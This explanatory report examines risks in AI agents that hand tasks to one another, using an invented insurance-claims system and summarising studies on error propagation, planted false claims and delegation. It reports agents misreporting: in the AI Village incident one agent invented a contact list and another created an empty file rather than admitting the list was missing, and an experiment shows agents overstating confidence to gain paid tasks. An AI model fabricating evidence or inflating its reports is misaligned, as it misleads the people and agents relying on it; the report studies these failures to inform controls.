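# Risk assessment for AI agents that hand tasks to one another

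## What AI agents pass to one another

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that software runs in a loop. The model writes the next step, and the software carries it out (a web search, a database query, a payment) and adds the result to the model's input before the next round. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, uses this loop to distinguish agents from workflows. A workflow is a program that calls a language model at fixed points and never loops.

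At any given moment, a model can use only what it learned in training and what is in its input, which engineers call the context. The context includes the instructions, the conversation so far, and the results of earlier steps. An agent that takes over work from another agent starts with whatever the software places in its context and has to fetch anything else with its tools.

A multi-agent system contains two or more agents, any of which can affect what another knows or does. Two agents that read and write the same folder form such a system, even if they never exchange messages and nobody planned it. The agents can also be identical. An organisation can run ten copies of one agent, and each copy has its own context and acts separately.

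A handoff is the point at which one agent passes an output, a task, data or authority to another.

### An illustration: four agents and an insurance claim

The following system is an invented example. A home insurer runs four agents:

- an intake agent, which reads a claim and its attachments;
- a records agent, which can open policyholder files;
- an assessment agent, which approves or refuses the claim and sets the amount;
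- a payment agent, which can send money.

A policyholder reports a burst pipe and attaches a plumber's invoice for €4,200. The intake agent extracts the facts and passes the claim to the assessment agent for a decision. The assessment agent queries the records agent about the policy's coverage, approves €4,200 and instructs the payment agent to pay.

A delegation is a handoff in which one agent asks another to do a task on its behalf, as when the assessment agent asks the records agent to look something up. The records agent's answer is also a handoff, but it is not a delegation because it passes on only a result. The delegation chain behind the payment starts with the insurer, which set the system up to handle claims, and runs through the intake and assessment agents to the payment agent. The insurer is the principal, the organisation on whose authority the money moves. The policyholder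 started the process but is not the principal, because they have no authority over the insurer's bank account.

### Outputs, tasks, permissions and data

An output is a finished result, such as the intake agent's line "burst pipe, 14 March, €4,200". If the assessment agent gets only that line and not the invoice, it cannot tell whether the intake agent misread the figure.

A task is a request for work, such as "check whether the policy covers burst pipes". Its wording determines how much the next agent investigates. An agent given this request has no particular reason to report that the policy lapsed in February.

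Permissions are the authority to act, such as to open a file or send money up to a set limit. Agents often pass them on without anyone writing them down. For example, in the software kit for building agents from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, a developer can list the tools that a new helper agent may use. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a helper without such a list inherits every tool available to helpers of its kind.

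Data, or context, is the material passed along with the work, such as attachments, files and the earlier conversation. Some of it may be irrelevant to the next step. For example, the payment agent needs an account number and an amount, but not the photographs of the policyholder's bathroom.

One short message can carry an output, a task, data and authority. For example, "Pay policyholder 4471 the approved €4,200, claim attached" contains an output (the approved amount), a task (pay) and data (the claim). The message also carries authority if the payment agent accepts it as sufficient approval.

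### What reaches the receiving agent

How much crosses at a handoff depends on the arrangement of the agents and, to a surprising degree, on the defaults of the software.

Many customer-service systems use a router, which classifies a request and sends it to a specialist agent. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a widely used kit for building agents, presents this transfer to the model as a tool with a name such as "transfer_to_refund_agent". According to the kit's *Handoffs* documentation page, the specialist takes over the conversation and by default gets its entire history. A developer can add a filter that shortens the history, for example by removing every earlier tool call. The developer can also require the model to supply a named field, such as the reason for an escalation. That field goes to the developer's code, which may log it. The specialist still gets the history unless a filter removes it.

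LangChain's framework, also widely used, instead leaves developers to decide explicitly which messages pass between separate agents. LangChain advises against sending one agent's full conversation to the next, because irrelevant reasoning may confuse the receiving agent and longer inputs cost more. It recommends passing only the two messages that record the transfer, with a summary if the next agent needs one. So a "handoff" can include the whole conversation in one product and hardly any of it in another. Assessors have to read the system's configuration to tell which, because the diagram will look the same in both cases.

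A fixed pipeline runs its agents in a set order. If the model has to trigger each transfer, it can omit the call and break the sequence. For this reason Docker, which makes software for packaging and running programs, provides a forced handoff. Once an agent produces its final response, the software sends the conversation and its full context to the next agent. A pipeline can also pass named fields. Reid and colleagues describe a claims-triage agent that sends a claim number, policy number, incident date, amount and list of documents instead of a paragraph of prose. Software can check a structured handoff for missing or malformed entries before the next agent starts, but these format checks don't show whether the amount is right.

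With an orchestrator and sub-agents, one agent divides the work, assigns the parts and assembles the results. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes this from a transfer to a specialist because the orchestrator calls other agents as tools and remains responsible for the final answer. The agents also pass each other much less text than in a transfer. Under Anthropic's default, the orchestrator passes a sub-agent only the text of its request, not its conversation, tool results or system instructions, and the sub-agent returns only its final message. (Developers can also allow a "fork", a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the conversation.) LangChain's *Subagents* lists a common failure of this design, in which a sub-agent does the work but leaves the results out of its final message.

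In the claims example, the assessment agent might ask, "Does policy 4471 cover burst pipes?" The records agent opens the file and replies, "Yes." The policy also excludes houses that have stood empty for sixty days. That clause is in the records agent's context but never reaches the assessment agent's, even though both agents follow their instructions.

Developers have reasons to accept such losses. In an example in LangChain's *Multi-agent*, answering a question about three programming languages takes roughly 9,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) with isolated sub-agents, and more than 14,000 when agents transfer the task in succession and the history grows.

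Agents of different organisations need a shared protocol, since neither side controls the other's software. Google published one, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June; version 1.0 followed in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the four objects that the protocol standardises. An agent card states what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as "working", "input required" or "completed". Messages carry text, files, links or structured data, and an artifact is the product of the task. The protocol does not expose an agent's tools, memory, model or plan to the other agent. If the insurer's assessment agent asks a repair firm's agent for a quote over A2A, it receives a price and the state "completed", but not how the repair firm's agent arrived at the price.

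### How common such systems are in 2026

For their report of August 2026, Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial services firms and start-ups that supply agents. They found that deliberate coordination between agents is rare. Organisations run several agents but seldom connect them. Most are either internal assistants whose work an employee can review or narrow customer-facing agents under strict limits. When a customer-facing system does contain several agents, a router typically makes a single transfer to a specialist. Often only one agent is active at a time and it receives the full original context, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

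Coding tools are the main exception, since they already start worker agents that handle parts of a job in parallel. Assistants that act for different employees may also interact by accident through a shared document or calendar. Reid and colleagues had not yet seen an organisation intentionally connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols, although they list ServiceNow's orchestrator, a commercial product that offers coordination across departments.

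"Rare" is a judgement here, not a measured rate. The report acknowledges advice from ten people on industry practice but gives no count of systems. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is a larger survey with older data. It collected 306 responses from people who build agents and analysed the 86 that concerned systems in production or pilot use. Among the 67 that answered a question about users, 92.5% served people and the rest served other software. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

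These figures fit the Australian picture of short, supervised runs. They do not show what share of systems are multi-agent, because a system that serves people may contain one agent or several. The survey's finding that 59% of deployed systems use more than one model does not show this either, because a single agent can send easy steps to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. Pan and colleagues also warn that their respondents probably skew towards their own professional networks, and advise against treating the numbers as fixed estimates of prevalence. Ghumare reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A, but that figure does not show how much work passes over the protocol.

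The four-agent insurer is therefore ahead of common practice. But an organisation can end up with a multi-agent system without building one. Reid and colleagues report that consumers' own agents are starting to appear as users of customer-facing services. For example, an insurer with a single intake agent has a second agent in its system when a policyholder's AI assistant files a claim.

### A vocabulary for risk

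The terms below mostly follow Reid and colleagues. The examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | In the claims system |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factor | A condition of the deployment that makes a failure more likely without being a failure itself | Agents describe claims to one another in free text |
| Failure mode | A specific way in which the system can fail | The assessment agent takes a repair estimate for the final invoice |
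| Likelihood | How probable the harm is | One wrong payment in 2,000 claims |
| Severity | How bad the harm is if it occurs | €300 overpaid, or a valid claim refused |
| Prevention | A control that acts before the failure | A required field for the invoice amount |
| Recovery | A control that detects a failure under way and limits its consequences | A one-day hold during which staff can cancel a payment |

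An organisation can have a risk factor for years without a failure. How much it should spend on controls depends on both the likelihood and the severity of a failure, so the same failure mode may justify a manual check on large payments but not on small ones.

"Evaluation" regularly causes confusion because it has different meanings in risk management and AI research. In ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, it means deciding whether a risk is acceptable, after identifying what could happen and analyzing how likely it is and what impact it would have. AI researchers use it to mean measuring a system's performance, which is part of analysis in the standard's terms.

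### Why safe agents can make an unsafe system

An insurer could put each of its agents through this process separately and approve them all. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) argue that this would not be enough, because agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. A simple calculation shows how this can happen even when no agent makes a mistake.

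Suppose that after a storm the insurer runs three copies of its payment agent. Each copy may make one payment a day of up to €10,000. The insurer has also set a cap of €25,000 a day on all automatic payments together. On Monday each copy receives a valid claim for €9,000 and pays it:

€9,000 + €9,000 + €9,000 = €27,000

Every copy stayed within its limit, but together they exceeded the cap by €2,000. Testing one copy at a time could not reveal this, because a single copy can pay out no more than €10,000.

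If *n* agents may each spend up to *L*, their limits are guaranteed to keep total spending within a shared cap *C* only when *n* × *L* ≤ *C*. Here 3 × €10,000 is €30,000, which exceeds the €25,000 cap. The insurer could lower each limit to a third of the cap, about €8,333, but it would then reject a valid €9,000 claim even on a day with no other payments. Adding a fourth copy would lower the limit to €6,250. If agents can start further agents on their own, nobody knows *n* in advance, and no fixed limit per agent is guaranteed to keep spending within the cap.

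A shared counter of the day's payments solves the problem, as long as each copy reserves its amount before it pays. If all three copies read "€25,000 remaining" in the same second and then send the money, the total is again €27,000. The safeguard has to be tested on the whole system because it depends on how the copies work together.

Most interactions between agents are harder to add up than payments. Reid and colleagues (2025) point out that each agent works from a partial view, that agents adapt to one another's behaviour, and that an early mistake can affect everything after it. More agents do not always mean more risk, since several agents that vote on an answer can sometimes correct an individual error. Organisations still need to test each agent separately, because every weakness of a single agent carries over into the system that contains it. Reid and colleagues also advise retesting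 any agent after a software update, since a new model version can change how the whole system behaves. For the insurer, a new model in the intake agent could alter the decisions of an unchanged assessment agent.

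## Errors that grow as work moves between agents

In the claims example, the assessment agent never learned that the policy excludes empty houses, because the records agent's one-word reply left the clause out. An omission like this becomes an error when the receiving agent guesses the missing information. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a contractor who asks a company chatbot to book a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot forwards the request as a plain-text sentence that omits the departure airport and class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually true at this company. Nothing in the request contradicts this guess, so the agent buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

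Uncertainty can also get lost in a handoff. For example, the records agent might write "policy probably active, February premium still to be confirmed", and the assessment agent might summarize this as "policy active". The payment agent then receives as fact something the records agent had not confirmed, and it cannot read the original note.

The task itself can change in the same way. The insurer wants its agents to decide whether to pay a claim. If the intake agent asks the assessment agent to "process" the claim, and the assessment agent asks the records agent for "the details needed to settle it", the records agent is already helping to pay a claim that nobody has approved. Reid and colleagues describe two causes of this drift. In a long exchange, an agent may stop following instructions from early in its context. Agents that work together for some time may also adapt to one another's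 interpretation of a task, until the interpretation they share no longer matches what the principal meant.

### An early count of failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) presents an early classification of these failures. According to *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the classification draws on more than 1,600 traces, the recorded runs of multi-agent systems, and distinguishes 14 failure modes in three categories: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the result. Reid and colleagues put misalignment between agents at roughly one failure in three. This category includes agents that withhold information, proceed without asking for clarification, depart from the task or act against their own stated reasoning.

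These figures are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often a system fails. A trace also cannot show what an agent would have done with a better message. Later researchers addressed this by planting known errors and following them from agent to agent, or by giving the same agent the same question with and without another agent's answer.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose that each of the insurer's four agents gets its step right 95% of the time. If errors are independent and no agent ever corrects another, the probability that all four steps succeed is

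0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 81.5%

Nearly one claim in five then contains an error. With twenty steps, only 35.8% of claims would come through without one.

Agents do sometimes correct mistakes, however. Let *e(k)* be the share of claims that are wrong after *k* steps. At the next step, the agent corrects a wrong claim with probability *c* and introduces an error into a correct one with probability *g*. The wrong claims after that step are the old errors that remain plus the new ones:

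*e(k+1)* = *e(k)*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e(k)*)*g*

If each agent introduces errors into 5% of the correct claims it receives (*g* = 0.05) and corrects 30% of the wrong ones (*c* = 0.3), then work that starts with no errors has 5% of its claims wrong after the first step. After the second, the share is 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 8.25%. The share of wrong claims, *e*, rises more slowly with each step and levels off when agents correct as many claims as they spoil. At that point *e* × *c* = (1 − *e*) × *g*, so *e* = *g*/(*g* + *c*), or 14.3% here.

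| Correction rate *c* | After 2 steps | After 4 steps | After 10 steps | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8% | 18.5% | 40.1% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 9.3% | 15.9% | 26.8% | 33.3% |
| 0.3 | 8.3% | 11.7% | 14.1% | 14.3% |

The correction rate hardly matters in a chain of two agents, but in a chain of ten it determines whether 14% or 40% of claims contain an error.

The formula leaves out a lot. It treats a claim as either right or wrong, so an overpayment of one euro counts as much as one of €4,000. It gives every step the same *g* and *c*, although a payment agent that never sees the invoice can hardly correct the amount. It ignores how an error looks when it reaches an agent, and the fact that one wrong premise can make further mistakes more likely. Agents that run on the same model may miss the same errors, which would make a second check worth less than the first. The formula also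 gives every agent a single predecessor, while real agents may receive the same false claim from several others.

### A false figure changes form

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested whether errors become harder to find as agents rework them. (A "hallucination" is a false statement that a model presents as fact.) In their system for writing financial reports, a researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a short narrative, and a reviewer checks the text for internal consistency. Each agent sees only the previous agent's output. Across 140 questions with known answers, Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures immediately after the first step, shifting amounts of money by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

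In their model, an error passes through four states, one after each agent: raw fact, derived calculation, narrative and "invisible". In their example, the researcher reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses that figure to calculate a rise of 8.3%, the writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the explanation. To find the mistake, a checker would have to trace the explanation back to the calculation, and the calculation back to the original figure. GPT-4o, which acted as a judge without access to the filings, flagged 72.0% of the false figures in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the final report.

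Singh and Pawar then ran the pipeline in three versions, using Gemini 2.5 Flash for every agent. The checks were simple programs that compared figures with known correct values.

| Version | Planted errors that survived | Reports free of them |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 60.7% | 18.6% |
| One check after the last agent | 58.4% | 20.0% |
| A check at each of the three handoffs | 16.2% | 68.6% |

The study's design suggests that the final check failed because no agent came after it to correct the errors it detected. This is a simpler explanation than the paper's, which is that information was lost along the way. Much of that information was still there. In an earlier run with GPT-4o-mini, a similar program found 67.1% of the false figures in the final text. A final check that could block a report or send it back might therefore have done far better than 58.4%, but the study did not test one.

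Early checks still have an advantage. The first check alone caught 75.4% of the planted errors, when they were still plain figures that a program could match. The two later checks together added 1.5 percentage points.

This overlap also means that multiplying the checks' escape rates can understate the risk. The paper models the sequence as a Markov process, in which the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the current state. It puts the chances of an error escaping the three checks at 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, which multiply to 10.6%. But 23.1% of the errors escaped all three, because the later checks mostly caught errors the first had already caught.

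The version without checks gives a rough estimate of *c*, the correction rate. Of the false figures still present at each step, about 5% disappeared at the analyst's, 29% at the writer's and 8% at the reviewer's, so a single constant for all steps is clearly wrong. Some of these disappearances were not corrections. By the end, 39.3% of the planted errors were gone, but only 26.6% were counted as corrected, presumably because the writer left some figures out.

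### Correct answers that agents abandon

The reviewer in that pipeline had no filings to compare the report with. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five models that did have all the evidence they needed to answer questions from five test sets. Each model answered once with the evidence alone and once with another agent's draft answer added.

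Models answered correctly on their own in 2,667 cases, but in 297 of these (11.1%) they switched to a wrong answer after seeing the draft. The share was 32% for one combination of model and test. In 77 of the 82 switches the researchers examined, the model had adopted the specific wrong answer in the draft.

The 11.1% figure understates the effect of a bad draft because it includes cases in which the draft was right. On a test that asks for database queries, GPT-4o-mini received 92 wrong drafts. It could solve 17 of these problems alone, but only 6 after reading the draft, so the correction rate in the formula fell from 18% to 7%. These counts are small, but they cover the errors a second agent is meant to catch.

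Gong and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. When they reversed a draft's conclusion and left the receiver's evidence unchanged, accuracy moved with the conclusion in all 11 combinations they tried. Presenting the draft as "unverified tool output" rather than a colleague's work made no measurable difference to the rate of wrong switches. Neither telling the model to prioritize the evidence nor letting it commit to its own answer first helped. Asking models to reason step by step helped some and hurt others. In many of the resulting records, the model cited the right passage and then gave the draft's wrong answer.

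Withholding all drafts does not solve the problem, because removing a correct draft lowered accuracy by 20.7 to 25.4 percentage points. A filter that removes suspect drafts helps only if most of the drafts it removes are wrong, and the share required depends on the quality of the drafts. Gong and colleagues calculate that this share would have to be at least 66% on the database test, where most drafts were wrong, and at least 94% on a reading test, where few were. Even a wrong draft can contain useful steps. In one set of 22 questions where a wrong draft helped the receiver, the correct answer usually appeared somewhere in the draft's reasoning.

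Better models upstream produced fewer wrong drafts, but their remaining errors still displaced correct answers. The experiments cover a single handoff, questions with one verifiable answer, and evidence of ideal quality, so they do not show how often this happens in open-ended work.

### Errors in the first step

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tests three agents in sequence on 673 multiple-choice questions. A planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the question after seeing that proposal, and a critic reviews the result. Barrak assigned GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to these roles in eight combinations. The planner's error rate ranged from 0.8% for Gemini on programming questions to 40.5% for GPT-4o on questions from standardised exams. Barrak concludes that the planner's errors are the strongest predictor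 of failure.

The method favours this conclusion because it assigns blame to the planner whenever all three agents answer wrongly, even if the question was too hard for any of them. In some combinations the same model filled all three roles, so a second or third attempt had little chance of a different result.

Reid and colleagues cite the study for the claim that later agents seldom repair early errors, but its evidence for this is also weaker than it seems. Barrak reports repair rates of 1.3% to 10.0%, but these appear to be shares of all questions, including those that needed no repair. The published counts allow a better estimate. In the two combinations where GPT-4o was the planner, it answered 213 of 526 exam questions wrongly, but only 84 final answers were wrong. Later agents must therefore have repaired at least 129 of the 213 errors, or 61%. On logic questions, the same calculation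 gives at least 26 of 162, or 16%.

If these minimums are spread evenly over two handoffs, *c* is about 0.37 for the exams and 0.08 for the logic questions. If *g* is 0.05, the formula then gives a long-run error rate of at most 12% for the exams and at most 38% for the logic questions. An insurer that measured its agents' correction rate on simple claims could badly misjudge how they handle difficult ones.

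### The pattern of connections

An agent in a chain hears a false claim from one source, but in other arrangements it may hear the claim from several. Xie and colleagues model this with an equation for *s*, the probability that a given agent has adopted a particular false claim by round *t*:

*s(t+1)* = (1 − *δ*)*s(t)* + (1 − *s(t)*)*f(t)*

This has the same form as the error-rate formula, with *δ* (delta) in place of the correction rate *c* and *f* in place of the new-error rate *g*. Unlike *g*, *f* grows with the number of agents that pass the claim on. If each of *m* such agents convinces the receiver with probability *β* (beta), then *f* = 1 − (1 − *β*)^*m*. For a group in which every agent hears every other, Xie and colleagues estimated *β* at 0.37, so one source convinces the receiver 37% of the time and three sources 75%.

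Xie and colleagues use this equation to derive a test for whether a rare false claim tends to spread. The test gives a warning when *βρ* > *δ*, where *ρ* (rho) is the spectral radius of the network, a number that rises as agents feed more of their output back to one another. For four agents that all receive one another's output, *ρ* is 3. For a one-way chain, *ρ* is 0, so the test never gives a warning, although an error can still travel from the first agent to the last. Xie and colleagues describe the test as a heuristic for early analysis that cannot predict the risk of a deployment.

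The researchers planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions, using six popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems. In five of them, every agent eventually adopted the notice, even when some agents were reviewers. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, a false claim reached 100% of the agents when it was planted with the coordinator, but only 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other when it was planted with a worker. A worker's claim could spread only if the coordinator accepted it first. In the claims system, the assessment agent has this central position, since it receives the intake agent's facts, queries the records agent and instructs the payment agent.

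The estimated *δ* was between 0 and 0.025, far below the 0.3 in the worked example. These estimates are probably close to a worst case, because the notice was in an agent's instructions, which models learn to follow. When the researchers instead inserted a bare false claim as ordinary input, it almost never affected the final product, except in one setting, where it did in 46.7% of runs. When they presented such a claim as company policy, it succeeded in 85% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks. How authoritative a statement sounds can therefore matter as much as where it enters the system, so dropping a word like "probably" can make a false claim more likely to affect the result.

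### Why the studies disagree

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports that errors shrink as work moves along a chain. In 250 runs with three agents writing about topics such as photosynthesis and black holes, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third. At the level of individual claims, 54.6% of the transitions between agents corrected or weakened a false claim, and 7.3% made one worse.

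The decline may have little to do with the handoffs. The published averages for each model match those for each position in the chain, which means that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B last. Llama might have scored 0.272 even if no other model had gone before it. A measure of factual accuracy also fell slightly over the same three steps, from 0.789 to 0.769. The paper's explanation is that agents deleted or overcorrected claims, and deleting claims can also reduce the number of false statements in a report.

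Part of the remaining disagreement comes from what the later agents could see. Singh and Pawar gave their reviewer only the previous agent's text, and most planted errors survived. Barrak showed every agent the question, and on some tasks later agents repaired most of the planner's mistakes. Gong and colleagues supplied full evidence, and models still abandoned correct answers. An agent therefore needs access to the source to correct a factual error, but may still fail to correct it.

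The studies also differ on where to place a check. Barrak's results favour checking the first agent, Xie and colleagues' favour the most connected one, and Singh and Pawar's favour checking just before a fact changes form. In the claims system, these recommendations lead to checks at two handoffs, comparing the intake agent's output with the invoice and the assessment agent's decision with the policy. The studies' percentages should not be applied to the claims system, because many come from older or smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini, and planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than those that agents make on their own.

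### The contact list that did not exist

In mid-2025, an error spread in the AI Village though no one had planted a false claim. The AI Village is a public experiment run by AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage. Agents from several companies share a group chat and files, and each has its own computer, email account and lasting memory. According to Reid and colleagues, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts.

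When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93" in the shared folder instead of reporting that the list was missing. Every agent that later came across the file took its existence as proof that the list was real. Claude Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox. The search lasted four days and took more than eight hours of each agent's time, although people repeatedly told the agents that there was no list. It ended only when a person stepped in.

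The file matters more here than the original invention, because it spread the claim without any message and looked like a second, independent source. In Xie and colleagues' equation, an agent that sees both the message and the file counts two sources, although there is only one. The case also limits what an organisation can expect from mixing models, since the error spread even though these agents came from different companies. However, this is a single incident and doesn't show how common such episodes are.

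### What the controls can and cannot catch

Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs more strongly than any other remedy. In their travel example, a form with fields for the departure airport and cabin class would have reached the booking agent with both fields empty, and the agent would have stopped and asked. They also quote engineers at GitHub who blame unreliable handoffs on "missing structure, not model capability".

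The experimental evidence for structured handoffs is weaker than the recommendation implies. Barrak compared simple pipelines with versions that used structured handoffs. The largest gain was 36.2 percentage points, on programming questions with Claude Sonnet 4 in all three roles, where accuracy rose from 61.4% to 97.6%. But as the planner in the structured pipelines, Claude already answered 96.1% of these questions correctly before any handoff. Working alone in a separate test, it answered only 53.5% correctly. Most of the gain must therefore come from different instructions or from the way the software read the answers. On the logic questions, structured handoffs changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +3.8 points. Singh and Pawar did not test structured handoffs and name this as a gap.

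Format checks catch missing values but not false ones. If the intake agent misreads the plumber's invoice and enters €4,700 instead of €4,200, the software accepts it. A range check would stop €4,200,000 but not €4,700. A form also holds only the information its designer thought to include. Without a field for how long the house stood empty, the sixty-day exclusion still gets lost, and without a field for "confirmed" or "unconfirmed", the doubt about the February premium gets lost too. A required field may even make matters worse if the agent guesses a value to complete the form.

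Early checks can catch a false value if they have something to compare it with. Singh and Pawar's checking programs had the correct figures, took less than a second in total and rejected a correct value only once in 266 interventions. An insurer can approximate such a reference by using separate software to read the amount from the invoice a second time, but it has no equivalent for a judgement like "the damage is consistent with a burst pipe". A check that compares figures also misses any figure an agent leaves out. In about a third of the cases that Singh and Pawar's checks caught, the next agent dropped the false figure but didn't insert the right one.

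Provenance labels record who created a piece of information and on what evidence. In the AI Village, such a label would have shown that Claude Sonnet had made the file itself and had no source for it. But a label cannot establish that a claim is true, since even a claim from a genuine invoice is false if the plumber wrote down the wrong amount. An organisation also cannot rely on agents to heed the labels, because the words "unverified tool output" made no measurable difference in experiments by Gong and colleagues. Labels are more dependable when ordinary software acts on them, for example by refusing to release a payment that rests on an unconfirmed field.

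Rollback returns a system to an earlier state that was still correct. Xie and colleagues tested it as part of a program that splits each message into single claims, compares them with confirmed ones and sends false claims back for correction. When they planted falsehoods, the full program kept 94% of final products clean in its strictest mode. When the program could still detect false claims but could not block or return messages, only 3.1% stayed clean, barely more than the 2.2% without any protection. The strictest mode used about 57,600 tokens for each usable result, while the fastest mode used 21,200 and kept 89% clean.

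Rollback depends on someone or something noticing the error, and every agent that builds on the error before then adds to the work that must be redone. The restored state also has to include shared files and memories, or the agents will find the false claim again. Above all, rollback works only inside the system. The insurer can restore its agents to the moment before the assessment, but it cannot recall €4,700 from a policyholder's account in the same way, which is the reason for the one-day hold on payments.

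## Choosing another agent and checking its work

Before the insurer pays the plumber's €4,200, it may want to check whether this is a normal price for the repair. None of its four agents can judge plumbing prices, so the assessment agent looks for an outside agent that can. It has to choose one, describe the task and decide whether to accept the answer.

### Advertised abilities

*We Have All the Cards* (2026) describes how an orchestrator chooses another agent over the A2A protocol. The orchestrator fetches the agent cards of one or more providers, and software places the free text from these cards in the model's context. The model then decides whether to call an agent, so its decision depends on text that the providers wrote.

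A card written honestly can still mislead the orchestrator. *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* (2025) points out that descriptions may leave out relevant abilities or overlap so much that the orchestrator picks the wrong agent. For example, "estimates building costs" and "reviews property repairs" both seem to fit a task involving a plumber's invoice.

Cards also lack information about quality. Mittal (2026) argues in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that they explain how to call an agent, but not how often its answers are right or what evidence supports its claims. A reliable agent and a careless one can therefore publish the same card. Mittal compares this to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot recognise quality pay only an average price, so good sellers leave. Mittal proposes test tasks with known answers, signed results from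 independent testers, and records of past performance. A false claim stops being profitable once getting it past these checks costs more than it earns. The argument is theoretical, and Mittal reports no measurements of real agent markets.

*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested which information helps a model choose another to work with. It let each of 11 models hand parts of a task to the other ten, and counted how often a model chose the one with the best earlier results on the relevant skill. Choosing at random would pick that model about 10% of the time.

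| Information about the other models | Delegations | Sent to the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% |
| Vendor claims and public leaderboards, in the instructions | 227 | 7.5% |
| Summaries by two judge models, in the instructions | 233 | 15.5% |
| Measured results, in the instructions | 250 | 20.8% |
| Measured results, only on request | 122 | 29.5% |

Cards listing vendor claims and leaderboard results led to worse choices than names alone, although one person compiled the cards and someone else might have written better ones. Letting the models request measured results doubled the share of good choices. But the models delegated much less often in that condition, so the number of tasks that reached the best model fell from about 48 to 36. The measured results may have prevented bad delegations more than they produced good ones. The quality of the final work did not change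 measurably in any condition, partly because the models rarely delegated.

Some models also favoured models from their own vendor. GPT-5.5 chose other OpenAI models 3.65 times as often as expected by chance, though over only 52 delegations. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose Google's models less often than expected by chance.

### Past results and stated confidence

Past results can be out of date, because a provider can replace an agent's model without changing its card. They can also rest on very few tasks. In one of the records that Gao and colleagues gave their models, Claude Opus 4.7 had passed 9 of 11 tasks on one skill, or 82%. Failing one more of those tasks would have lowered this to 73%. An insurer can run longer tests on its own agents and control when their models change, but it usually cannot do this with another company's agent.

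The assessment agent could instead ask how confident the other agent is. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks. A second agent running the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct. With GPT-5.2-Codex the average estimate was 73%, but 35% of the solutions were correct. With Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 77% and 22%, and with Claude Opus 4.5 they were 61% and 27%.

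An organisation could correct for this if successes received higher estimates than failures, but the estimates barely distinguished the two. Given one success and one failure, the reviewer rated the success higher only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Estimates made before any work began did slightly better, at 53% to 64%, but this difference may be due to chance.

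An agent that knows its chance of success may still overstate it. In an experiment in *The Confidence Game* (2026), researchers told an agent its true probability of success and let it choose what confidence to report to a user, who would pay a fee to delegate the task. In one setting, the agent reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, where its true chances were low. An outside agent paid for each job may have the same incentive to overstate its abilities.

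### Google DeepMind's proposal

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose a framework for the whole delegation process, from defining a task to accepting the result.

Their rule for defining tasks, "contract-first decomposition", lets an agent delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent splits the task until the available checks can verify each part. The insurer could split "Is this invoice fair?" into "Is the hourly rate within the usual range?" and "Do the line items add up to €4,200?", but it would still have no precise way to check whether the plumber needed to open the wall. Splitting also adds handoffs, each of which can lose information.

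The framework offers four ways to verify a result. The delegating agent can inspect it, a trusted third party can audit it, the receiving agent can supply a cryptographic proof, or several agents can judge it, with a reward for those in the majority. A proof can show that a language model ran correctly on a given input, but the model's answer may still be false. When several models judge a result, those that share the same error can form the majority and earn the reward.

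Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation from trust. Reputation is an agent's public record, while trust is one delegator's judgement about a specific task. A delegator may therefore not trust an agent with an excellent reputation to handle a high-stakes payment. Agents can also inflate their reputation by accepting only easy tasks, so the paper suggests signed credentials for particular skills instead of a single score.

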